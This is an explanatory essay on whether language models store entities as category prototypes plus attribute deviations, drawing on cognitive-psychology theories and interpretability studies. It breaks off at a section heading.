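# Do language models encode entities as prototypes plus attribute deviations?

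## How do prototype, exemplar and conceptual-space theories say categories are stored?

Penguins are birds, but unlike most birds they do not fly. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, usually gets both facts right, so the numbers inside it must encode both in some form. The model might store a summary of a typical bird and a record of how penguins differ from it. It might store many particular birds and compare penguins with those. Or it might store only properties (has feathers, lays eggs, swims), with no typical bird. Psychologists have argued about much the same options for human memory since the 1970s, and their theories supply most of the vocabulary for the argument about models. Eleanor Rosch, the psychologist best known for prototypes, declined to claim that the mind stores categories as prototypes, although the word now tends to suggest that.

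### The numbers inside a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them: the token's activation vector. Every layer updates that vector, partly with information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "penguin" comes to reflect the sentence as well as the word. After the last layer the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. The score is the dot product of the final activation vector with the candidate's unembedding vector, a fixed list of numbers that the model learned in training. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

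a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Dividing the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Much research on how models work internally starts from the idea that a property corresponds to a direction in this space, so that moving a vector along the direction makes the model treat the thing as, say, more able to fly. To look for such a direction, researchers often fit a probe. They collect activation vectors x for texts where the property holds and texts where it does not, then find a vector w and a threshold b such that w · x is above b for the first group and below it for the second. A probe that works on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model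 uses it.

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them: it is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction and each f is its strength on this input, with nearly all the strengths at zero. One dictionary entry, direction and strength together, is a latent. Researchers label a latent afterwards, usually by looking at the texts on which it is strong.

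### Prototypes

Early laboratory work on concepts mostly used categories with strict definitions, such as "everything red", but natural categories seldom have them. Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), argued that natural categories arise because people want a lot of information for little effort and because the attributes they perceive occur in clusters. Wings, for example, occur with feathers far more often than with fur. A category that matches such a cluster lets people predict many attributes from one, and some members have more of the cluster's attributes than others.

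In *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975), people listed attributes for category members whose typicality others had already rated. The members rated most typical shared the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. Where an attribute has a scale, such as size, typical members also tend to have the category's mean value.

Psychologists have found effects of typicality nearly everywhere they have looked. People confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than the same sentence about a less typical bird. Children learn typical members of a category earlier, and adults name them first when asked to list its members. Rosch also pointed to ordinary speech, in which people call a penguin "technically a bird" but wouldn't say that about a robin. Similarly, "sparrows" can replace "birds" in a sentence about twenty or so birds twittering on the telephone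 wires, but "turkeys" makes the sentence ludicrous.

Typicality is easy to confuse with graded membership, the idea that a thing can belong to a category more or less. There is evidence for graded membership too. In *Natural categories* (1978), Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked thirty students to judge 540 pairs of items and categories in two sessions. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions. Penguins, by contrast, are clearly birds but atypical ones. This makes them a useful test case, because a system that merely placed them near the edge of "bird" would wrongly represent their membership as uncertain.

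As Rosch insisted, these findings do not settle what people store in memory. She wrote that to speak of a prototype is "simply a convenient grammatical fiction". The data are judgements of how typical each member is of its category. They rule out some theories, such as one in which people store only a list of necessary and sufficient attributes, but they fit several kinds of storage, including a set of remembered examples.

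The stronger claim, that people form a summary and classify by it, comes from other psychologists. Michael Posner and Steven Keele proposed it in 1968, and Stephen Reed gave it a formal rule in 1972, which Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, restate. The prototype of category C has on each dimension m a central value p(C, m), usually the mean of the members' values. For colours the most common value serves better, since people who have seen red and blue examples do not behave as if they had seen purple ones. The distance of a new item i from the prototype is then

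D(i, C) = Σₘ w(m) |x(i, m) − p(C, m)|

where x(i, m) is the item's value on dimension m and w(m) is the weight that the person gives the dimension. The item goes to the category with the smallest D.

The main objection to storing a category as an average is that this loses too much information. For example, if small birds tend to sing and large ones do not, the average bird is medium-sized and sings a little, which doesn't show that singing is linked to small size.

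### Exemplars

In Medin and Schaffer's alternative, people store no summary of a category. A new item acts as a cue that retrieves similar stored cases, and the person classifies it by the categories of those cases. *The generalized context model* (2012), a chapter on the later version of the theory, describes the bird category as the whole collection of sparrows, robins, eagles, ostriches and so on that someone has met.

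Medin and Schaffer calculate similarity by giving each dimension a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 for a match and smaller for a mismatch, and multiplying these numbers together. One serious mismatch can therefore make the overall similarity very low. A mannequin resembles a person in many respects, but its value for being alive is near zero, so the product is near zero. In a model that adds up evidence, the many resemblances would still contribute to the mannequin's similarity to a person.

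A small example from their paper shows how far the context model departs from the prototype rule. Figures vary in colour, form, size and position, each coded 1 or 0. Category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001; category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The most common values give 1111 as the prototype of A and 0000 as the prototype of B. A new figure, 0101, differs from each prototype on two dimensions, so with equal weights the prototype rule gives each category a probability of 0.5. The context model, with every mismatch worth 0.3, gives the following.

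| Stored figure | Category | Mismatches with 0101 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | A | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1110 | A | 3 | 0.027 |
| 0001 | A | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0000 | B | 2 | 0.09 |
| 0011 | B | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1100 | B | 2 | 0.09 |

Category A's similarities add up to 0.417 and B's to 0.27, so the probability of answering "A" is 0.417 / 0.687, or 61 per cent. Nearly all of A's advantage comes from one close neighbour, 0001. More generally, for a mismatch value s, one near case and one distant case together contribute s + s³, which exceeds the 2s² contributed by two intermediate cases by s(1 − s)². This difference is positive whenever s lies strictly between 0 and 1.

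The context model therefore predicts that two items at the same distance from their prototype will differ in difficulty if one has more close neighbours in its own category. Additive models, including prototype models, predict no such difference. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer found that the context model explained the results better.

Robert Nosofsky extended the idea to continuous dimensions, and his version is the one that later work mostly uses. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, sets it out in three steps:

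d(i, j) = [ Σₘ |x(i, m) − x(j, m)|ʳ ]^(1/r)

s(i, j) = e^(−d(i, j))

P(J | i) = Σ N(j) s(i, j) over exemplars j in J ÷ Σ N(k) s(i, k) over all exemplars k

Here i is the new item, j is a stored exemplar, and x(i, m) is the position of i on psychological dimension m. The exponent r sets the kind of distance. With r = 1 the differences add up ("city-block" distance), which suits dimensions that people can easily attend to separately; r = 2 gives straight-line distance. Similarity s falls exponentially with distance. N(j) is how often the person encountered exemplar j, and P(J | i) is the probability of putting i in category J. Since e raised to a sum is a product of exponentials, with r = 1 the similarities on each dimension multiply, as in Medin and Schaffer's model. The full model adds an attention weight for each dimension and a sensitivity c that multiplies the distance. Raising c reduces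 the influence of distant exemplars until only the nearest ones matter.

Nosofsky's reanalysis of an experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth suggests that summing over exemplars is different from averaging them. People had learned to sort descriptions of individuals into two clubs. Each description had three relevant attributes, and having more 1s than 2s meant Club 1, though other values complicated some cases. People never saw the description 111 during learning. Afterwards they were most confident that 111 belonged to Club 1, but they were much more confident of having seen 112, 121 and 211, which had come up often, than of having seen 111. If they had stored only a prototype, 111 should also have felt the most familiar. An exemplar model with one free parameter predicted the order of both sets of ratings almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.95 for classification and 0.94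 for recognition.

The same model can also explain why typicality differs from membership. Nosofsky proposed that an item's typicality depends only on the numerator of the fraction, its summed similarity to the category's exemplars, whereas classification depends on the whole fraction. He applied this to an experiment by Lyle Bourne in which figures with exactly one of two critical features always belonged to the concept. In one condition, figures with both features belonged only three times in four. People classified the figures with both features as members less often (79 per cent of the time, against nearly 100), but picked them as the better example 71 per cent of the time when choosing between the two kinds. Penguins would show the reverse pattern. Few remembered birds are similar to them, so their typicality is low, but those few are other penguins, all labelled "bird", so they would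 still be classified as birds.

People classify a prototype they have never seen about as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on, and over several days they forget the trained patterns faster than the prototype. Both results seem to suggest that people store a summary of the category. Exemplar theorists answer that a prototype resembles many stored cases at once, whereas a given training item may closely resemble only itself, as Nosofsky and Johansen argue. If forgetting blurs the stored cases together, people lose more accuracy on an item they recognised by its own memory trace than on one that is fairly similar to many stored cases.

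*"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) simulates this effect. In the model, every experience leaves a separate trace. A cue activates all the traces at once, each in accordance with its similarity to the cue, and memory returns their sum. Given a category's name, the simulation returns an abstracted prototype, although no single trace stores one. It is therefore hard to infer from behaviour how people or language models store categories, because a prototype in the output may have been formed during retrieval.

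Defenders of prototypes can answer the objection that averages lose information by allowing a category several prototypes, such as one for small songbirds and another for large seabirds. John Anderson's "rational model" of 1990 works this way, grouping cases into clusters. But Nosofsky's *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* (1991) proves that when each cluster holds a single exemplar, Anderson's model becomes Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model. So without a limit on the number of prototypes, prototype and exemplar theories are no longer distinct alternatives.

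### Conceptual spaces

Prototype and exemplar theories both place items at points in a space but say little about the space itself. *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) describes it as a set of quality dimensions, the respects in which people find things alike or different, such as temperature, weight, pitch and brightness. An object is a point with a value on each dimension, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects. Some dimensions are probably innate, while others are learned, as when a child stops confusing the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass.

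On this account, a natural concept is a convex region of such a space, meaning that everything between any two points in the region is also in it. If two shades both count as red, so does any shade between them. Gärdenfors found support in colour words and in vowels, which form roughly convex regions when plotted by their two main resonant frequencies.

Convex regions have middles, and this is how prototypes come in. The most central point is the most typical case, whether or not any real thing sits there. Nor does it need a value for everything: the prototypical bird has a general shape but presumably no particular age or colour. The derivation also runs backwards. Start with a set of prototypes, give every point to its nearest one, and the space falls into cells, a pattern known as a Voronoi tessellation. With straight-line distance the cells are always convex, and the algebra is short.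 A point x is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q when |x − p|² < |x − q|². Expanding both sides and cancelling |x|² leaves

x · (p − q) > (|p|² − |q|²) / 2

The boundary is flat, and a cell enclosed by flat boundaries is convex.

That inequality has the form of a probe, with w = p − q and the right-hand side as the threshold, so a nearest-prototype rule for two categories is a linear probe. But a linear probe that separates birds from mammals is weak evidence of stored prototypes, because many arrangements of points allow a flat boundary between the two, and most of them don't involve stored prototypes.

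Critics have mainly attacked the convexity requirement. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that every argument for it rests on controversial assumptions. The Voronoi argument, for example, depends on how distance is measured. With city-block distance, a point counts as "between" two others if it lies anywhere in the box they span, so the only convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. A box can cover children's ages from 2 to 12 and their range of heights, but it cannot represent the fact that older children are taller. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018), in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, respond by dropping convexity but keeping a central point. Their concepts are fuzzy star-shaped sets, in which a straight path runs from some central point to every member without leaving the set, and membership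 gradually decreases outwards. These sets can be slanted, so they can represent correlations between dimensions.

Gärdenfors concedes the more practical difficulty that the dimensions are well known for colour or pitch but not for "bird". He suggests describing an animal's shape with a hierarchy of cylinders, which would place a penguin's body fairly well but would not represent whether it flies. In language models, by contrast, anyone can measure the coordinates of the activation vectors, but nothing guarantees that these coordinates, or any directions among them, are qualities in Gärdenfors's sense.

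### Defaults, frames and average faces

All of these theories treat a penguin as a point in a space, and none requires it to be stored as a deviation from anything else. They therefore don't quite match the "prototype plus deviation" idea, which has closer precursors outside these theories.

In 1969, Allan Collins and Ross Quillian described a semantic network in which categories form a hierarchy, with canary under bird and bird under animal. Each property is stored at the highest level where it generally holds, so "can fly" appears once, at bird. A search for whether canaries fly starts at canary, finds nothing relevant and moves up to bird. For penguins, "cannot fly" is stored at penguin, so the search stops before it reaches the default. This avoids storing shared properties repeatedly and handles exceptions well, but it handles typicality badly. Robin and ostrich are both one step below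 bird, so people should take equally long to verify that each is a bird, but they verify robin faster. In 1975, Collins and Elizabeth Loftus proposed a network whose links differ in strength, which fits the reaction times but gives up much of the hierarchy.

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Marvin Minsky proposed structures called frames, each representing a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. A frame's top levels are fixed and hold what is always true of the situation, while its lower levels have slots for particulars. Minsky supposed that these slots normally come already filled with default values, which new information can displace. A frame therefore contains many details that nothing in the situation warrants. Minsky largely intended this, because such presumptions let someone act on the likely case without proving it first.

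In semantic networks and frames, an exception replaces a default. If a model instead represents a penguin by adding a deviation vector to a bird prototype, the prototype still contributes the typical bird's tendency to fly, and the deviation has to cancel it.

The additive version appears in face research as norm-based coding, the theory that people store an average face and represent each individual by the difference from it. The direction of the difference identifies the person and its length measures how distinctive they look, so lengthening it produces a caricature. David Leopold and colleagues reported in 2001 that after people look for a while at an "anti-face", which lies on the opposite side of the average from some individual, the average face begins to look like that individual.

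Tim Valentine, who set out the idea of a face space in 1991, pointed out that distinctive faces may be easy to recognise simply because few other faces lie near them. This exemplar explanation doesn't require a stored average. Supporters of a stored average reply that the after-effects are stronger along lines through the average than along other lines of the same length. That is probably their best evidence, though exemplar models have since reproduced some after-effects of this kind.

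## What exactly does "prototype plus deviations" claim about a model, and what would count as evidence?

Norm-based coding carries over to language models with hardly any change. A typical bird takes the place of the average face, and the vector for each kind of bird is the typical bird plus that kind's departures from it:

x = m + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

Here x is the activation vector for an entity, m is the prototype of its category, and each d is an attribute direction, such as a direction for flying. Each a is the size and sign of the entity's deviation from the prototype along one of these directions, and e is the remainder. For a penguin, the a for flying would be negative and the a for swimming positive. If this view is right, only a few a's should matter and e should be small.

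### Three rivals

On the exemplar view there is no m. The model holds vectors for many particular cases and answers a question about a new one from the cases most like it:

answer = Σ s(x, xⱼ) yⱼ ÷ Σ s(x, xⱼ)

where xⱼ is a stored case, s is a similarity such as Nosofsky's, and yⱼ is 1 if case j can fly and 0 if it can't. "Bird" is just a label on some of the cases. Language models do have a mechanism of roughly this shape. In the attention step, a token's vector takes in a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, and the weights grow exponentially with a dot product.

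On the attribute-only view,

x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

where b is the same for birds, bridges and everything else, and the a's are attribute values rather than departures from anything. "Bird" is then a region, much as in Gärdenfors's spaces: the part of the space where the values for feathers, beaks and eggs are high. This rival is the hardest to tell apart from the prototype view, because one can always write a prototype as b plus its members' average attribute values. The two equations then describe exactly the same points, and the disagreement is only about whether the model does anything with m.

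On the identity view,

x = u + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

where u belongs to one entity alone, so that the penguin's u has nothing to do with the robin's. The model can use u like a key in a database, to look up whatever it learned about penguins in training. (If u were itself only a fixed bundle of attribute values, this view and the attribute-only view would describe the same points too.)

### Why the equation is empty on its own

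Without a limit on the number of directions or the size of e, the prototype equation fits every possible x, because any vector equals any other vector plus the difference between them. For example, if m is the vector for "lawnmower", the vector for "penguin" equals m plus some deviations.

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, write the vector for "cat" as a longer chain, animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal), and suggest reading the difference between "polar bear" and "bear" as something like white fur. The terms cancel, so this sum is also exact, as it would be for any three unrelated words. The equation becomes informative only when they try to recover the right chain from a noisy image vector.

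Computing m as the average of the members creates further patterns that look like findings. For example, four birds described by three features (flies, feathers, swims) could have a mean of (0.75, 1, 0.5).

| Bird | Features | Deviation from the mean | Dot product of deviation and mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (1, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, −0.5) | −0.0625 |
| Sparrow | (1, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, −0.5) | −0.0625 |
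| Penguin | (0, 1, 1) | (−0.75, 0, 0.5) | −0.3125 |
| Duck | (1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0, 0.5) | 0.4375 |

Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so their dot products with the mean do too. The deviations therefore appear to be at right angles to the prototype on average, although no single one of them is. The average dot product would be zero for any four vectors, so a value near zero is not evidence about how the model represents birds.

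The deviations must also point away from one another. Suppose k siblings have deviations of equal length L, and let c be the average cosine between pairs. The squared length of their sum is zero, and multiplying it out gives

0 = kL² + k(k − 1)L²c

so c = −1/(k − 1). That is −1 for two siblings, −1/3 for four and about −0.02 for fifty. The birds' deviations differ in length, but their average cosine still comes to −0.30. Robin and duck have two features in common out of three, and the cosine between their original vectors is 0.82. The cosine between their deviations is −0.6, which makes them look like near opposites.

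Brain imaging researchers have already met this problem. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013), in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, simulated brain responses to faces and houses with a correlation of 0.3. After they subtracted the average response, the correlation was −1, as it must be with two conditions. They concluded that such negative correlations do not indicate opposing patterns of brain activity, although some earlier studies had interpreted them that way.

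Two more patterns follow from using the mean. The first is that deviations from it are short, in the sense that the total squared distance from the members to their mean is smaller than to any other single point. For the four birds, this total is 1.75, compared with 9 from the origin. This helps explain a result in *Instantiation* (2018), which compared vectors for individuals such as Einstein with two candidate vectors for their category. The average similarity was 0.55 to the mean of the category's individuals but only 0.16 to the vector for the category's noun, such as "scientist". Some of this large gap is expected because a mean is close to the vectors it averages.

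The deviations of k siblings from their own mean never span more than k − 1 directions, so k − 1 "attribute directions" can always reproduce the siblings perfectly. This is also why categories of random words can form the same simplices as kinds of animal, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports. A sensible control is to repeat every measurement on made-up categories of the same size and count only what the real categories show beyond that baseline.

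### Which vector is the prototype?

Averaging may not be the best way to get m. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of category vector in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The first was the mean of the members' activation vectors. For the second, they approximated the model's step from a member to its category (from "Osaka is part of" to "Japan") with a linear map, then ran the map backwards from the category. For organisms, the mean gave the right parent category in 44 per cent of test cases, and the vector from the linear map did so in 72 per cent.

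They then subtracted the vector for an entity's real category from its activations and added the vector for another category. When the vectors were category means, the model ranked the new category above the old one 18 per cent of the time for organisms and 10 per cent for people. With learned vectors, the figures were 57 and 65 per cent. So if this model uses prototypes at all, they are probably not the category means.

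There are other ways to define m. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, look for a direction on which all of a category's words score about the same and stand well apart from the rest of the vocabulary. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derive a definition from how a very simple network, with no non-linear steps, learns to predict the features of items such as canaries and oaks. The network learns a sum of "modes", each of which captures one distinction, such as birds versus fish. A mode has a position for every item, which serves as the item's typicality, and a list of feature weights, which serves as the prototype. The prototype is an average over all the items, weighted by typicality. Typical fish have negative positions on the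 bird–fish mode, so they get negative weight, and the prototype is closer to a caricature of a bird than to an average bird.

*Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (Hill, 2024) proposes a simpler version, in which a word's prototype is its input embedding, the fixed vector that a model looks up for the word before any layer has run. The layers then adjust this vector to the context. The various kinds of bird would be centred on the vector for the word "bird". This is hard to reconcile with the similarity of 0.16 between entities and their category's noun, although those entities had proper names and were not kinds of bird. An advantage of Hill's version is that the model already contains m, so a researcher cannot create it by averaging.

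### Are the deviations sparse?

One substantive claim is that each deviation needs only a few attribute directions. This fits badly with a prototype that is a mean. In the table, every bird deviates on flying, even the robin, because no bird has the mean value of 0.75, and the four deviations have eight non-zero entries in total. If the prototype is (1, 1, 0) instead, robins and sparrows don't deviate, ducks deviate on swimming, and penguins deviate on flying and swimming. That makes only three non-zero entries, but the total squared distance rises from 1.75 to 3. A prototype made of usual values, like the defaults in a frame, therefore gives the fewest non-zero entries, although the mean gives the smallest total squared distance.

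Finding sparse deviations does little to distinguish the prototype view from the attribute-only view. If birds share most of their attribute values, those values cancel when a researcher subtracts the prototype, even if the model doesn't represent one. The exemplar view does not treat the prototype as a special reference point, so the difference between a penguin and a similar seabird should be at least as sparse as that between a penguin and the typical bird. On the identity view, every deviation includes a part unique to that entity, which no set of shared directions will capture.

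An experiment could learn the directions from half of the birds, then measure how much of each remaining bird's deviation can be reproduced with, say, three of them. Made-up categories would provide the baseline. The total number of directions also needs a limit, because a dictionary with one entry per animal is as sparse as possible. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about images, noting that the sparsest explanation of a picture of a cat is the concept "cat". The experiment could also swap the remainder e between two birds. If the model then names the wrong bird, e encodes identity and is not noise.

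### Does one direction serve many entities?

If "cannot fly" is a reusable deviation, penguins and ostriches should share it. To test this, we can estimate its direction from other birds, for example by comparing emus and kiwis with gulls and finches, then add it to the vector for "robin" and subtract it from the vectors for "penguin" and "ostrich". This should change the model's answers about flight in all three cases without changing its answers about feathers. Comparing the whole deviations of penguins and ostriches is a poor test, because penguins swim and ostriches run, and because deviations within a category tend to point away from each other.

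Finding a direction for flightlessness that penguins and ostriches share would count mainly against the exemplar view. A model that worked from stored cases would treat penguins as flightless because of the penguin cases and ostriches as flightless because of the ostrich cases, so it would not need a common direction. The attribute-only and identity views predict a shared direction as much as the prototype view does. Testing bats and mice might help separate these views. If "flies" is a free-standing attribute, the direction learned from birds should also work on mammals. If the direction works only among birds, it looks more like a departure from a bird norm.

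Any test has to change the vectors as well as read from them. When Sakata and colleagues learned their map in one domain, such as places, and applied it in another, such as people, it often still identified the right category. Swapping category vectors worked far less well across domains, and for some pairs it almost never succeeded. They moved entities between categories rather than changing attributes like flight, but a flight direction could easily have the same limitation.

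Static word vectors are a useful baseline here. Researchers compute these fixed lists of numbers, one per word, from which words occur together, and there is no running model that could use them. If static vectors also pass a test for shared directions, the test measures word associations. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies this control to a "pain axis" that other researchers had reported in 25 language models. It runs the same representational tests on averaged static vectors of the same sentences.

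### Does the model use the two parts separately?

The prototype view depends on this claim. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe how the points are arranged, from features of the model, which its computations use. A prototype could easily be a feature of the activations without being a feature of the model. For example, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) sorted everyday objects into categories by comparing vectors from language models with category prototypes, and got up to 92 per cent right. But the researchers supplied the sorting rule, so the result shows only that the categories form well-separated groups, which is consistent with all four views.

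Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out a stricter test in *RAVEL*. They run a model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace one component of its activations with that component's value from a text about Tokyo. If the component encodes the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. They call the rate at which this happens Cause. Then they make the same replacement for "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French, and Iso is the rate at which answers about other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two rates. A low score may mean that the method used to find the component is poor, or that the model doesn't represent the two attributes separately.

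Two replacements would test this claim on birds. Replacing the penguin's deviation with the robin's should change the model's answer about flight but not its answers about feathers or whether the penguin is a bird. Replacing the penguin's bird prototype with the fish prototype, while keeping its deviation, should change its feathers to scales but leave it black and white. Sakata and colleagues have done part of the second experiment. They turned the baseball player Hank Aaron into a soccer player in the model, but failed to turn LeBron James into a tennis player. Their score measures only whether the new category overtook the old one, which corresponds to Cause. We still don't know whether the model had Aaron's other facts right after the change, which is the Iso half.

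Even a perfect score would not rule out the attribute-only view. Adding the difference between the fish mean and the bird mean changes feathers, beaks and gills together because the means include all of these attributes. A test can avoid this problem by using a property that is new to the model, for which it can have no attribute direction. Suppose the model learns that birds are "daxable". If it stores a bird prototype, the new fact can attach to that prototype, and every bird should inherit it, including penguins. If it stores only attributes, the fact should spread to whatever resembles a typical bird.

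In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) ran this experiment on four small open models. One of their measures of similarity is based on people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out. It represents "bird" as the average of the vectors for individual birds, and rates a penguin as less similar to "bird" than a bee is (0.82 against 0.92). The researchers trained a method to find the component of the activations that determines whether the model extends the new property, then tested it by swapping that component between prompts. At the best position in each model, the swaps had the expected effect 80–85 per cent of the time on a balanced set of pairs. On pairs where the object belongs to the category but doesn't resemble it, or resembles it but doesn't belong, the success rate dropped to 63–67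 per cent. When similarity was measured by word meanings instead, the rate dropped by only three to five points on such pairs.

A component that tracked only similarity should have got most of the awkward pairs wrong, so membership has some effect in these models. But a "bird" component separate from resemblance to birds should not have lost so much accuracy. This evidence suggests that the models mix membership with resemblance, which none of the four views quite predicts.

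### Does the default come back?

In a frame or a semantic network, deleting an exception restores the default. The prototype view implies the same for a language model. If we remove whatever marks penguins as flightless, the model should answer that they fly, because m is still in place.

A model can produce this result without storing a prototype. Subtracting the penguin's deviation on flying raises its value from 0 to 0.75, the mean for birds. The researcher computed that mean and inserted it, so any model that uses the value will now answer that penguins fly.

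A fair test has to find whatever marks a bird as an exception without using the bird mean. SAE latents may help, because a latent has a natural "off" state. If the model stores departures from a typical bird, there could be a latent that is active for penguins and ostriches but not for robins, and switching it off should make the model predict that penguins and ostriches fly. Switching it off should not make the model predict that tortoises fly, since typical reptiles don't. If the model stores only attributes, a "flies" latent that is active for robins but not for penguins is more likely, and there would then be no active latent to switch off for penguins.

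On the exemplar view, a model that can't use the penguin cases will answer from the next most similar ones. Those might be puffins, which fly, or great auks, which didn't, so the outcome should vary from bird to bird. On the identity view, the deletion may fail because u is still there and later layers can look up the fact about penguins again. An experimenter would therefore have to make the deletion at every layer before concluding that no default exists.

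The simple network that Saxe and colleagues studied suggests what a returning default might look like. As the network learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, its prediction that the salmon can fly first rises and then falls. The network learns the broad modes first, which raise the prediction because one of the two animals can fly. It then learns the bird–fish mode, which lowers the prediction again. Deleting that mode from the trained network would give the salmon and the canary the same value for flying, 0.5, halfway between the correct values of 0 for the salmon and 1 for the canary. A language model that had learned in this way would probably respond to a similar deletion by giving "yes" an intermediate probability when asked whether penguins can fly, so the experiment should measure that probability and not just whether the top answer changes.

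## Do category vectors and their members' differences appear in model geometry?

Category vectors appear in the sense that words from a real category share a component that words from a random category lack. The evidence about differences is weaker. A subcategory's difference from its parent category tends to be at right angles to the parent, as Park and colleagues predicted, but most of this pattern probably comes from how researchers calculate the vectors.

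### Which angles count?

Park and colleagues study only the last step of a model, where word y gets the score h · γ(y). Here h is the final activation vector and γ(y) is the word's unembedding vector. This step doesn't use the angles between unembedding vectors, and those angles are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh leaves all the scores the same but may completely change the angles.

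To talk about right angles at all, then, one needs a reason to prefer one A to the others. Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as the language of the next word and the sex of the person it refers to, to have orthogonal directions. They approximate this by "whitening" the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the whole vocabulary. Whitening shifts these vectors so that their mean is zero, then rescales them so that their variance is 1 in every direction. The results depend on the rescaling, since the right angles disappeared when Park and colleagues only centred the vectors.

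### A vector for "is an animal"

A vector v for "animal" has to meet two requirements. Adding it to h must make animal words more likely. It must not change the relative probabilities of anything below "animal" in the hierarchy, such as mammals against birds, or of anything unrelated, such as English against French. Adding v to h changes the log-odds of word y₁ against word y₀ by

v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀))

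If both words are animals, this has to be zero, so all animal words must have the same dot product with v. The same argument applies to any two words that are not animals, and a suitable choice of origin makes their common value zero. This gives Theorem 4 of the paper. For a v of length 1,

v · g(y) = b if y is an animal word, and 0 if it isn't

where b is positive. Park and colleagues then stretch v to length b. An animal word's position along the stretched vector, measured as v · g(y) / |v|², is then 1, and any other word's position is 0.

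If the theorem held exactly, typicality could not vary along the category vector, because "robin" and "penguin" would both be at 1 on the vector for "bird". That is correct for membership, but robins should be more similar to a bird prototype than penguins are. Typicality, if the geometry encodes it, would then have to be in other directions. However, Park and colleagues expect a trained model to satisfy the theorem only approximately, with members' positions scattered around 1 by much less than the gap between members and other words.

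To estimate these vectors, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. For each concept, they collected all the words below it and added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the concepts with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. Because of the 50-word minimum, the "children" in this study are themselves categories, so it tests how mammals relate to animals but not how penguins relate to birds.

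The obvious estimate of a category vector is the mean of its members' vectors. Park and colleagues instead used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for a direction on which the members have a high average and little spread:

d = Cov(members)⁻¹ × mean(members), rescaled to length 1

v = (d · mean(members)) d

Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight of any direction on which members differ from one another. An ordinary inverse is unreliable when there are more dimensions than words, so they used a regularised version. They also tried plain means, but preferred the first method because the members' positions varied less under it. But some of the variation it reduces might be typicality. A method that reduces spread will tend to remove typicality along with everything else that varies among members, so a narrow spread wouldn't show that the model doesn't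 encode typicality.

### Why the differences should be orthogonal

Theorem 8 concerns the difference between a category and a subcategory:

v(animal) · (v(bird) − v(animal)) = 0

v(animal) must not influence choices among animals, such as narrowing from animals to birds. It has the same dot product with every animal word, so it is orthogonal to the difference between any two of them. Under the inner product that Park and colleagues assume, it is also orthogonal to v(bird) − v(animal). Similar arguments show that v(animal) is orthogonal to v(bird) − v(mammal), and that each step down a chain of categories is orthogonal to the step before it.

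By Pythagoras's theorem,

|v(bird)|² = |v(animal)|² + |v(bird) − v(animal)|²

so narrower categories have longer vectors, and the cosine between a child and its parent is the parent's length divided by the child's.

This is an additive picture, with a category vector replacing the prototype m, but it fits badly with defaults. Suppose the theorem held for penguins and birds, and v(bird) contained some tendency to fly. The penguin's deviation would have to cancel that tendency, which would give the deviation a negative dot product with v(bird) unless another part of it compensated. If the deviation really is orthogonal to v(bird), the simplest reading is that v(bird) contains what all birds share and leaves out what is only usual among them.

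### What the measurements showed

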